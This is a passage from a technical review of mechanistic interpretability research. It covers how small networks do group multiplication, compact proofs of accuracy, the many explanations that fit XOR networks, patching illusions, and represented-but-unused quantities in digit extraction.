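| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

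Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also lowered the loss in both cases. Stander and colleagues had counted this against the matrix explanation, which did not predict it. Wu and colleagues gave a reason for the drop that has little to do with cosets. ReLU(t) equals half of t plus half of |t|, and in their account of the network, the contributions from t cancel. Switching to |t| therefore doubles what remains, which makes a correct network more confident. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but their results only weakly support it.

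### How the neurons fit together

Wu and colleagues concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons combine. Their explanation uses what they call a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that each matrix of a representation ρ permutes. For the standard representation of S5, the smallest useful ρ-set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each place. For permutations of four objects, the equivalent vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron.

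The network's logits are approximately a sum of circuits, each with its own ρ-set B and a fixed vector a:

f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′ · ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)]

The sum runs over all pairs of vectors b and b′ in B, so it has 25 terms when B has five vectors. The permutation x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity exactly when z = xy.

For the standard representation, the formula scores a candidate z by subtracting a penalty from a constant. Multiplying a with each of the five vectors gives each place a number, as in the coset example. For each object, the formula compares the place it has reached after y with the place it would need to be in for x to move it to where z puts it. It subtracts the reached place's number from the needed place's number and applies ReLU. The penalty is the sum of the results over the five objects.

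Take the x and y from the start of this section and the wrong candidate that leaves every object where it began, with the numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 for places 1 to 5:

| Object | Place reached after y | Place needed before x | Difference | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (number −2) | 1 (number −4) | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 (number −4) | 3 (number 0) | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 (number 0) | 2 (number −2) | −2 | 0 |
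| 4 | 4 (number 2) | 4 (number 2) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 (number 4) | 5 (number 4) | 0 | 0 |

The right product has no penalty, because every object is already where it needs to be. Every other candidate has a penalty. The reached places and the needed places are the same five places, each in some order, so the differences between them always add up to zero. If the differences are not all zero, at least one is positive. This argument works for any five different numbers.

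Each term of the sum is a coset neuron of the kind Stander and colleagues described, and the vectors come from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have both properties exactly when they come from a ρ-set. The new claims concern the whole layer: all neurons in a circuit use the same vector a, and every pair of vectors is present with equal weight. Without these conditions, the score need not depend on x⁻¹zy⁻¹ alone, so the right answer's margin may be wider for some input pairs than for others. The score under these conditions also differs from the trace, although both are highest at the right product. This difference is probably one reason traces left about 15% of the logit variance unexplained.

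The account also explains a puzzling result from the earlier work, that networks learn the standard representation of S5 much more often than another four-dimensional representation. The other representation's smallest ρ-set has ten vectors, so a complete circuit for it needs 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard representation. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set reproduces the order of how often networks learn them, which ranking by dimension does not.

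### Turning an explanation into a proof

To test their account, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is. Someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee a similar accuracy with less computation. An explanation is therefore better if it guarantees higher accuracy with the same computation, or the same accuracy with less.

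The proof comes from a program called a verifier. It receives the network's weights and an explanation, which here labels each neuron with a representation and its vectors, and it returns a lower bound on accuracy. The bound must never exceed the true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. Otherwise, an "explanation" could simply assert that the network is always right. The verifier therefore uses the explanation only as a guide to what it should calculate, and checks the result against the real weights:

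1. It builds an idealised network that follows the ρ-set formula exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to the best wrong one.
3. It calculates an upper limit on the error, meaning how much of that margin the real network could lose through its differences from the idealised one.
4. It counts the input pairs for which the margin is larger than the error. Their share of all pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

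Suppose the idealised network gives the right answer a logit at least 10 higher than any other. If the real network's logit for the right answer is at most 3 lower than the idealised network's, and its logits for wrong answers are at most 4 higher, the right answer still leads by at least 3. If the explanation is false, the idealised network will usually be either inaccurate or very different from the real one. The verifier then returns a valid but uselessly low bound, often zero.

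The ρ-set formula saves computation in the second step because it depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. The idealised network therefore has the same margin for every input pair, so the verifier needs to run it on only one pair instead of all 14,400. In the third step, the verifier bounds the error by comparing weights, without calculating all 120 logits for each pair. The verifier's running time grows with the square of the group's size, whereas the time to check every input grows with the cube.

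### What the proofs showed

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, and checking every input showed that nearly all were perfectly accurate. The ρ-set verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input, but this excludes the time spent searching for the explanation. That search included a fragile clustering step, which the researchers ran several times per network, keeping the version with the best bound. Choosing the best version is legitimate because a sound verifier never returns a bound above the true accuracy, but the repeated runs meant that the method did not save time overall.

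Neither earlier explanation produced a useful guarantee by itself. For cosets, the verifier returned 0% every time. The coset explanation requires a neuron's two inputs to cancel when the product is in the coset, but it doesn't specify how large their sum is otherwise or the exact output weights. The verifier has to assume the worst about whatever is unspecified. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary, so the 0% result shows that the explanation is incomplete rather than false.

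Most of the other 55 networks got a bound of about zero from the ρ-set verifier too. The researchers inspected the networks and found 45 that departed from their account. In some, the vector a was not the same for all neurons. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a worse solution. In others, some pairs of vectors were missing from the sum. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum, much as Yip and colleagues found that modular-addition networks approximate an integral, but they have not shown this.

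The 55 networks that fit the account had an average bound of 91.7%. The average for all 100 was 50.4%, so the other 45 contributed almost nothing to it. It also follows that roughly ten networks fit the account but received a guarantee below 95%. A low bound can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong for a network or only that the proof is too crude.

All 100 networks, including the 45 exceptions, had neurons that followed both cosets and representations, so a researcher applying the standards of the two earlier papers would have counted them all as explained. Wu and colleagues discovered from the failed proofs that many were not. The account failed more often for other groups, in 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five.

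### Multiplication without inverses

All of these explanations assume that every member of the group has an inverse. Ordinary multiplication with remainders breaks this assumption. Modulo 15, both 4×3 and 14×3 give 12, so nothing can undo multiplication by 3. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 165, where the same problem arises.

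They propose that the network sorts numbers by the largest factor they share with the modulus. Modulo 15, the numbers that share the factor 3 are 3, 6, 9 and 12. These form a group in which 6 is the identity. For example, 6×12 = 72, which leaves a remainder of 12. Within this group, 12 does have an inverse, 3, because 12×3 = 36, which leaves a remainder of 6. The network could therefore first determine which class the product belongs to and then use traces to score the candidates in that class, as in the algorithm of Chughtai and colleagues.

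Traces calculated this way explained between 71% and 99% of the variance in the logits, depending on the class. The fit was worst for the numbers that have ordinary inverses, where the original algorithm should apply unchanged. Chen and colleagues did not work out how the neurons combine the two inputs, and they describe their evidence as only correlational. Similar evidence could not distinguish between the matrix and coset explanations in S5, so the proposal is plausible but largely untested.

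### Larger networks

In the first compact proofs, those that took less computation guaranteed lower accuracy, which makes the method hard to scale. Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy the number that receives the most. Checking all 16.8 million inputs takes about 140 trillion operations and gives the true accuracy, which averages 99.92%. A proof that uses only part of this explanation of the networks considers only inputs with at most three different numbers. It takes about 34 million operations and guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy. The best proof that uses the full explanation takes about 2 million operations and guarantees at least 70.2%.

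The guarantee weakens because small errors accumulate. The attention scores depend on a product of several matrices, and this product is very close to a simple pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. However, a proof that simplifies each matrix separately must assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice.

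Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate compact proofs automatically, rather than by hand, for a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. It uses a crosscoder, a separately trained model that describes the activations of many layers as combinations of shared features. To bound the error after each layer, the method multiplies the previous bound by the most that the layer can stretch a difference, then adds any new error from the layer. If each layer could triple a difference, an initial error could grow 81-fold over four layers. The method gives informative bounds for single MLP layers but none for the whole model.

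Other researchers prove more modest claims. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits that provably give nearly the same output as the full network for every input within a small distance of chosen examples. They feed the same input to the circuit and the network, and use existing verification software to check whether the outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance. On four small image classifiers, circuits selected by testing sample inputs passed this check in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the classifier. The certified circuits always passed and were only slightly larger, but finding each one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for selection by sampling. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a similar approach to claims about what attention heads attend to.

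These guarantees cover small regions around particular inputs, whereas a compact proof covers the whole task. They show that a circuit is sufficient but do not identify the algorithm it carries out. Even so, Hadad and colleagues note that verification software cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

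## The XOR function: listing every explanation that passes the tests

A compact proof shows how much of a network's accuracy one explanation can guarantee, but not whether a different explanation would do just as well. Méloux and colleagues studied that question in networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations and test each one. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the accepted tests. The term comes from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if the data determine its value uniquely.

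Their main example is XOR ("exclusive or"). It takes two inputs, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to build it from simpler logic gates, including these two:

1. (A or B) and not (A and B)
2. (A and not B) or (B and not A)

| A | B | XOR | Method 1: "at least one", "not both" | Method 2: "A but not B", "B but not A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
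| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both methods always give the right answer, but a researcher can tell them apart by patching. Suppose the input is A = 1, B = 0, and the researcher replaces the first intermediate quantity with its value for A = 1, B = 1. In method 1, "at least one" is still 1, so the output stays at 1. In method 2, "A but not B" changes from 1 to 0, and so does the output.

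### The search

The example network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues searched it with both the "where-then-what" and the "what-then-where" strategy.

For the first search, they tried every way of deleting neurons and connections, and kept the circuits with a circuit error of zero. They then interpreted each remaining neuron as a logic gate. An interpretation assigns each neuron a gate and a cut-off, and labels activations above the cut-off 1 and those below it 0. The interpretation is a consistent mapping if applying each neuron's gate to the labels of its input neurons always gives that neuron's own label.

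For the second search, they took a formula for XOR, assigned its intermediate quantities to groups of neurons in every possible way, and patched those neurons. They required an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. Since XOR has four possible inputs, this means success on all 16 pairs of original and donor inputs.

Neither search found a unique explanation. The first search found 85 perfect circuits in the network, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. In the second search, Méloux and colleagues tested only two formulas by hand. Both fitted perfectly, and together they had 159 perfect minimal mappings, not counting redundant variants of the same mapping.

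### How different the explanations are

Méloux and colleagues define incompatibility broadly, counting two explanations as incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. Their appendix lists the explanations of a second XOR network of the same size, and many of these differ less than you would expect from the large totals.

One neuron in that network had an activation above 0.321 when both inputs were 0, between −0.003 and 0.321 when one input was 1, and below −0.003 when both were 1. The neuron computes "not both" if the cut-off is −0.003 and "neither" if it is 0.321. One circuit containing this neuron had 24 consistent interpretations, 12 for each reading. But the neuron distinguishes three cases, and the two readings conflict only because the method allows two values per neuron.

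Other interpretations differ only in situations that never arise. A neuron in the next layer could be an "or" gate applied to "not both" and "neither", or it could copy "not both". The two gates would disagree only if "neither" were true and "not both" false, which is impossible. Once the cut-offs are fixed, two interpretations of the same circuit can differ only in this way.

The second search gave a similar result. Four of the 56 XOR formulas fitted this network perfectly. One is method 1, and another is method 1 with its intermediate quantities negated, so that "at least one" becomes "neither" and "not both" becomes "both". The other two add a redundant step. None uses the intermediate quantities of method 2. The location was also ambiguous, because two neurons carried information about whether at least one input was 1, and either could represent that quantity in the formula. The patching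 tests therefore pointed to roughly one method for this network but allowed several locations and wordings.

### Larger networks and richer tasks

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

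Networks trained on harder tasks had fewer explanations. XOR is an easy test, since a circuit only has to get four answers right, and one that answered at random would pass one time in 16. Méloux and colleagues therefore trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly between one gate and four, and did not change significantly after that. A network with more to do has fewer spare neurons, which gives some reason to hope that explanations of demanding tasks will be less ambiguous. Training to a much lower error also reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but only modestly.

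To test a larger network, they trained one with two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list the circuits of the whole network, so they treated its final part as a separate network and fed it the activations that the first part produced. This final part had 3,209 valid circuits, each of which forms a circuit for the whole network when joined to the complete first part. The result shows that the ambiguity persists with realistic images. It is weaker evidence that the ambiguity persists in larger networks, because the part they searched was about as small as the XOR networks.

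Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. They also question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving out any component. Researchers could also require several independent kinds of evidence to agree.

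### Circuits in language models

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. Researchers have since looked for it in language models.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as by producing D after "A B C D … A B C". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and ran the extraction three times for each condition. The circuits differed in structure, even between runs under the same condition.

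However, the differences had little effect on what the circuits did. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and with the same procedure they found circuits that differed in both structure and function. They conclude that an extraction method returns one of many equivalent circuits for a single mechanism.

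Language models may have other kinds of ambiguity besides this milder one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) searched exhaustively within groups of 12 neurons in three small language models. The models answered questions that require two facts. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 candidate neurons and patched all 4,096 subsets of them to see which made the model rank the intermediate fact above the final answer. Among the questions where patching all 12 had this effect, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce it alone in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. This happened more often when the model's confidence in its answer was low (13 of 15 cases) than when it was high (4 of 13), although Yavuz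 chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data. The location of an effect is therefore often ambiguous in language models too, but these experiments do not show that rival algorithms fit equally well.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

The number of explanations that pass also depends on how flexible the mapping between algorithm and network is. Distributed alignment search (DAS) allows only rotations, so each intermediate quantity has to lie along straight directions in the activations. The underlying theory doesn't require this restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without it, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves the task.

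The proof rests on a few assumptions, which the paper argues are realistic. The most important are that, at every layer, different inputs always produce different activations and every possible answer can be reached from some activation. The first lets an arbitrarily complex mapping identify the input from the activation and compute whatever quantity the algorithm needs. The second lets the mapping output, after a patch, an activation from which the later layers will produce the predicted answer. The mapping therefore does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, much as a linear probe can add two numbers that a model has only stored.

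Sutter and colleagues showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. They trained a small network to decide whether the items matched in both of two pairs or in neither. With rotations, IIA was high in the early layers but fell substantially in the third, which suggests that the separate comparisons are easy to find only in the early layers. With a flexible non-linear mapping, IIA was close to perfect at every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared.

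They then tested whether Pythia models could name the recipient in sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. Non-linear mappings could align a candidate algorithm with models that had never learned the task, and reached an IIA of 100% even on untrained models.

The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists. A researcher might not be able to learn it from limited data, and it might not work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on names absent from its training data, IIA was low. Testing on clearly different kinds of input can therefore expose some false alignments that new examples of the same kind may not.

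Another option is to keep the restriction to linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers then knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, so they may lose little by keeping the restriction. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the IIA of linear mappings tracked the model's accuracy during training much more closely than the IIA of non-linear mappings did. They found this suggestive but could not formally justify preferring linear mappings on that basis.

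### Patches that create their own pathway

Linear patches can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden neurons hold x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The first neuron is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

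Suppose the input is 1 and the donor input is 5, so the hidden neurons hold (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A researcher patches along the direction halfway between the first two neurons. The activations differ by 4 in the first neuron, and the patch adds half of this difference to each of the two, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced x. But the third neuron, which normally carries x, is unchanged. The output changed because the patch activated the dormant second neuron, using the difference in the disconnected first neuron.

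Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on another task that involves naming the recipient of an object. They used DAS to find a direction in one MLP that seemed to encode the order of the two names. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured by logit difference, by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, as its reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

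*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". It argues that the check is unreliable because the third neuron in the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, also fails it. Removing the part of that neuron's direction that cannot affect the output leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the network returns 1.8 instead of 5.

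The 20% figure comes from patching with a shortened direction, since removing part of a direction reduces its length. If the researcher first rescales it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, because only one direction in this network's hidden layer affects the output. The check cannot distinguish the two directions with or without rescaling, so the copying network neither supports nor refutes the check.

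The evidence from GPT-2 matters more. Wu, Geiger and colleagues note that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the preference by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. They also found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is evidence against the idea that such directions reveal something the MLP has learned. The criticism is stronger for a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in that experiment on a single pair of facts, and Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that it probably would not work for any other pair.

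The dispute is partly about what an explanation is for. Wu, Geiger and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it lets a researcher control the model's behaviour through interventions. Méloux and colleagues observe that a misleading direction can still meet that standard, and that an explanation may not need to be unique if the goal is prediction and control. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The comparison is limited because a direction that works under patching can still give a wrong account of how the model works without intervention. Someone who wants to know whether a model adds before it multiplies needs that account to be right.

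*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong in arithmetic. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1-8B stores this carry, replacing it with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Ordinary DAS could not find directions that did this reliably, but the paper found them with a slightly more flexible linear mapping, which can also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates.

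The mapping had joined two unrelated directions. One distinguished problems with a carry from those without, and the other raised or lowered the answer by ten. Removing both directions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them to add, although other parts of it may have compensated. The same method could also link a carry to changes in the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible addition algorithm would do.

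Sutter and colleagues regard the examples that Makelov and colleagues found as a special case of this problem, which they distinguish from the lack of a unique explanation. A search could return only one explanation with a high IIA, and that explanation could still describe a connection that the patch created.

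## Extracting digits in another base: quantities present but not used

An algorithm can look like the right explanation of a network because all of its intermediate quantities are present in the activations, even when the network's answer does not depend on them. Darade and Thorat found such a case in small transformers they trained to extract one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number N, a base B and a position D, and the answer is the coefficient of B^D when N is written in base B.

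In base 16, 255 = 15×16^1 + 15×16^0, so the coefficients of 16^1 and 16^0 are both 15. The prompt for the coefficient of 16^1 is "N 255 B 16 D 1 O", where O marks the start of the answer, and the network should continue with "15".

### The formula and its intermediate quantities

A single formula gives the right answer for every prompt:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. For 255 in base 16, the steps are:

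| D | B^D | N / B^D | Rounded down | Answer (remainder after dividing by 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |

The formula suggests three intermediate quantities: the power B^D, the quotient N/B^D and the rounded quotient. Other methods would produce different ones. For instance, a solver could first find the remainder when N is divided by B^(D+1), then divide that remainder by B^D and round down.

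The value of D is the last token before the O. Attention only carries information forward, so the power cannot appear before that token. A network that followed the formula in stages might calculate the quotient there and pass it on, leaving only the final remainder to calculate at the output.

### How well the networks solve the task

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks from different random starting points, on numbers from 0 to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. They held out some number-base pairs, but every number and base in those pairs appeared in training as part of other pairs. On the held-out pairs, the networks gave the exact answer 99.83% of the time on average.

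This score rules out a pure lookup table, but it is weaker evidence of a general method. For any base tested, about nine in ten numbers appeared in training, so a network tested on 255 in base 16 had probably seen 254 in base 16, which has the same digit at D = 1.

Larger numbers are much harder. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) reports that only eight of 108 models reached 98% accuracy at converting whole numbers of up to a trillion from one base to another. All eight were converting between bases where one is a multiple of the other, such as 4 and 8. Converting a whole number is a bigger task than extracting one digit, but the contrast suggests that the method Darade and Thorat's networks learned may only work in a small range.

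### What the probes could read

Darade and Thorat fitted linear probes at each token and layer. At D's value, the probes recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotients with an R² of 0.96. Two baselines help interpret these scores.

One baseline was a linear model that received only N, B and D, and it explained much less of the variance. A linear probe can calculate a sum from stored inputs but not a power or a quotient, so the network's non-linear layers must have contributed something.

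The other baseline was the same network before training, with random weights. Darade and Thorat report that training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained network's R² and a perfect score of 1 for B^D, but only 32.8% for the quotients. Given the trained network's R² of 0.96 for the quotients, this implies that the untrained network already scored about 0.94, so the quotients were almost as easy to read from random layers as from trained ones.

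A probe could also reach an R² of 0.96 and still be useless for finding the digit. Most of the variation in the quotients comes from prompts with D = 0, where the quotient is N itself. Across all prompts in base 16, an R² of 0.96 corresponds to a typical error of about 50, while the rounded quotient for D = 1 is never more than 62.

The perfect score for B^D has a different weakness. The probe data contained only ten bases, and Darade and Thorat split it at random, so the same bases appeared in both the fitting and test sets. Ten bases allow fewer than 60 combinations of B and D, so a probe with 384 weights may have memorized a value for each combination. Holding out entire bases would have been a stricter test.

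### What the answer depends on

To find out what the networks use, Darade and Thorat first blocked attention to D's value from the two output positions, where the network produces the two digits of its answer one at a time. They blocked this attention in the first layer, then in the first two, and so on, and repeated the procedure from the last layer backwards. The early layers mattered most. In a five-layer network that they trained as a check, blocking it in the first two layers reduced accuracy from 99.89% to 64.46%. The quotients became easier to read only in later layers, which is a first hint that this attention carries something other than the quotients.

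They then patched the link, replacing everything the output positions receive from D's value, at every layer, with the equivalent from a donor prompt. Each donor differed from the original in only one of N, B or D, and had a different answer.

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts when the original prompt asks for the digit of 255 in base 16 at D = 1. The correct answer is 15. The last column gives the result over all test prompts.

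| Donor | If the link carries D | If it carries B^D | If it carries the rounded quotient | If it carries the finished digit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 100 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 6 | Original answer |
| B = 10 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 5 | Original answer |
| D = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Donor's answer in 99.84% of cases |

The 9s appear because the donor supplies a power of 10 or a quotient of 25, while the output positions still have the original base, and 25 mod 16 is 9.

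The result for D fits every hypothesis, because changing D also changes the power, the quotient and the digit. A network that passed on any of these would have switched to the donor's answer. The donors that differ in N or B separate the hypotheses. A different N should have changed the answer if the output used the quotient from this token, and a different B should have changed it if the output used the power. Neither did, even though probes could read quantities that depend on N and B from the same token. Only the hypothesis that the link carries D predicts all three results.

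The patching result also applies to methods that nobody tested separately. The alternative method described above needs the remainder of N after division by B^(D+1), which depends on both N and B. If the output had relied on that remainder being read from D's value, donors with a different N or B would also have changed the answer.

Replacing everything that passes along a link is a stronger test than changing only the direction that a probe has found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that ordinary linear regression, the kind of probe that Darade and Thorat used, can favour directions that a network ignores. For uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight on each one is

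weight = covariance with the target / variance of the activations

An ordinary probe can put a very large weight on a direction along which the activations barely vary, even when their covariance with the target quantity is tiny or accidental. Emneby and colleagues showed this with people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, by copying the component along one direction from one person's activations to another's. Copying along the ordinary probe's direction left the error in the predicted decade as high as with no intervention. They then fitted probes to the same activations with a penalty on large weights, choosing its strength by the effect on the model's output. Copying along the resulting direction roughly halved the error.

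Darade and Thorat's patch replaced every direction at once, so its lack of effect can't be due to a probe finding the wrong direction for the quotient. Swapping only the probe's direction would have left that possibility open.

### Tracing the routes to the output

To see how the three inputs reach the answer, Darade and Thorat searched backwards from the output positions for circuits of attention links. They kept each link whose removal lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points. These circuits contained about a fifth of the connections and reached 93.40% accuracy. N, B and D follow mostly separate routes through them to the output and combine late.

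This agrees with the patching result, but the circuit does not explain the final computation. The search removed only attention links and kept every MLP, so the circuit still includes any arithmetic the MLPs do at the output positions. The missing six points of accuracy also show that some discarded links matter. Darade and Thorat describe the circuit as sufficient for most answers but do not claim that it is the smallest or the only one.

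### What the experiments refute

The experiments refute the claim that the network works out B^D or the quotient at D's value and sends it to the output positions, which then finish the calculation. The network could still use the formula, because the layers at the output positions could calculate the power, divide, round down and take the remainder after N, B and D have arrived separately. Those layers could equally use another method or a collection of special cases.

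The finding also concerns prompts in the order N, B, D. Training included all six orders. When D comes first, the network could combine it with the other inputs at more tokens before the output.

The title *Represented Is Not Computed* is easy to misread because Darade and Thorat use "computed" to mean "used in forming the answer". In the ordinary sense, the trained network probably does compute B^D at the position of D's value, since training made B^D much easier to read there. They suggest this may happen because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a calculation that the output positions need may also run at earlier tokens, where nothing uses the result. If so, the unused quantities are a clue to what happens at the output, and the formula may be closer to the truth than the patching results make it seem.

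### Other tasks with known intermediate quantities

Researchers have found similar gaps in other networks, though often with weaker tests. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, examined a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly updating its activations. Probes could read facts, such as whether a row broke the rules, with about 90% accuracy, but removing the probes' directions did no more damage than removing random ones. The problem that Emneby and colleagues describe does apply here, because the network may use the same facts along other directions. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe could read the carry in arithmetic, but that changing the carry direction at one token and layer did not control the answer. It likewise cautions that the model may still use the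 carry.

Whether a quantity appears to be used can depend on which part of the network researchers test. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. They could decode nesting depth with probes, but removing that information from the residual stream had little effect. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with one point for a random link. However, further interventions on the inputs to attention indicated that depth and distance help direct this link, so the network seems to use them to select the matching bracket even though it doesn't need them afterwards.

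*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) found the opposite on a related task. Removing a direction for the number of open brackets reduced the share of fully correct sequences to almost zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Singh changed only the final activations, so the result shows that the last step relies on this direction, but not how the network produces it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) also found that, in an image model that counts objects, patching some activations changed the answer even though probes read the count from them poorly.

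Some networks do appear to use the quantities that a formula suggests. In *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026) trained two-layer transformers to add 1 to a binary number (for example, turning 1011 into 1100). Each bit flips if all the bits to its right are 1, and otherwise stays the same. The formula therefore needs two intermediate quantities, the original bit and a carry indicating whether the bits to its right are all 1.

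Lu and colleagues searched for the original bit and the carry with distributed alignment search (DAS). For 16-bit numbers, the direction for the original bit had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.98 after the first layer's attention. The carry's IIA was 0.53 there, about what guessing would give, and rose to 0.96 after the MLP that follows. In untrained networks, both stayed near 0.50. The jump across the MLP is good evidence that the network calculates the carry there and uses it later, although DAS can create a connection that the network doesn't normally use.

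Probes alone could not have distinguished this network from Darade and Thorat's. The probes decoded the bit and the carry with at least 97% accuracy, but patching along their directions gave an IIA of only 0.68 to 0.82.

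## Whole-number arithmetic in language models

The networks in the earlier cases each learned a single task, whereas a general language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, with the same weights that it uses for everything else. Given "36+59=", it can still produce 95 in one step, without writing out intermediate steps. Many models have a single token for every whole number up to some limit (999 in Llama 3), so they predict any answer within that range as one token at the "=" position.

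The two leading accounts of how language models do whole-number arithmetic disagree. One describes a single geometric operation on numbers, and the other describes a large collection of simple rules in individual neurons. The studies behind these accounts examined some of the same models, so differences between networks can't fully explain the disagreement.

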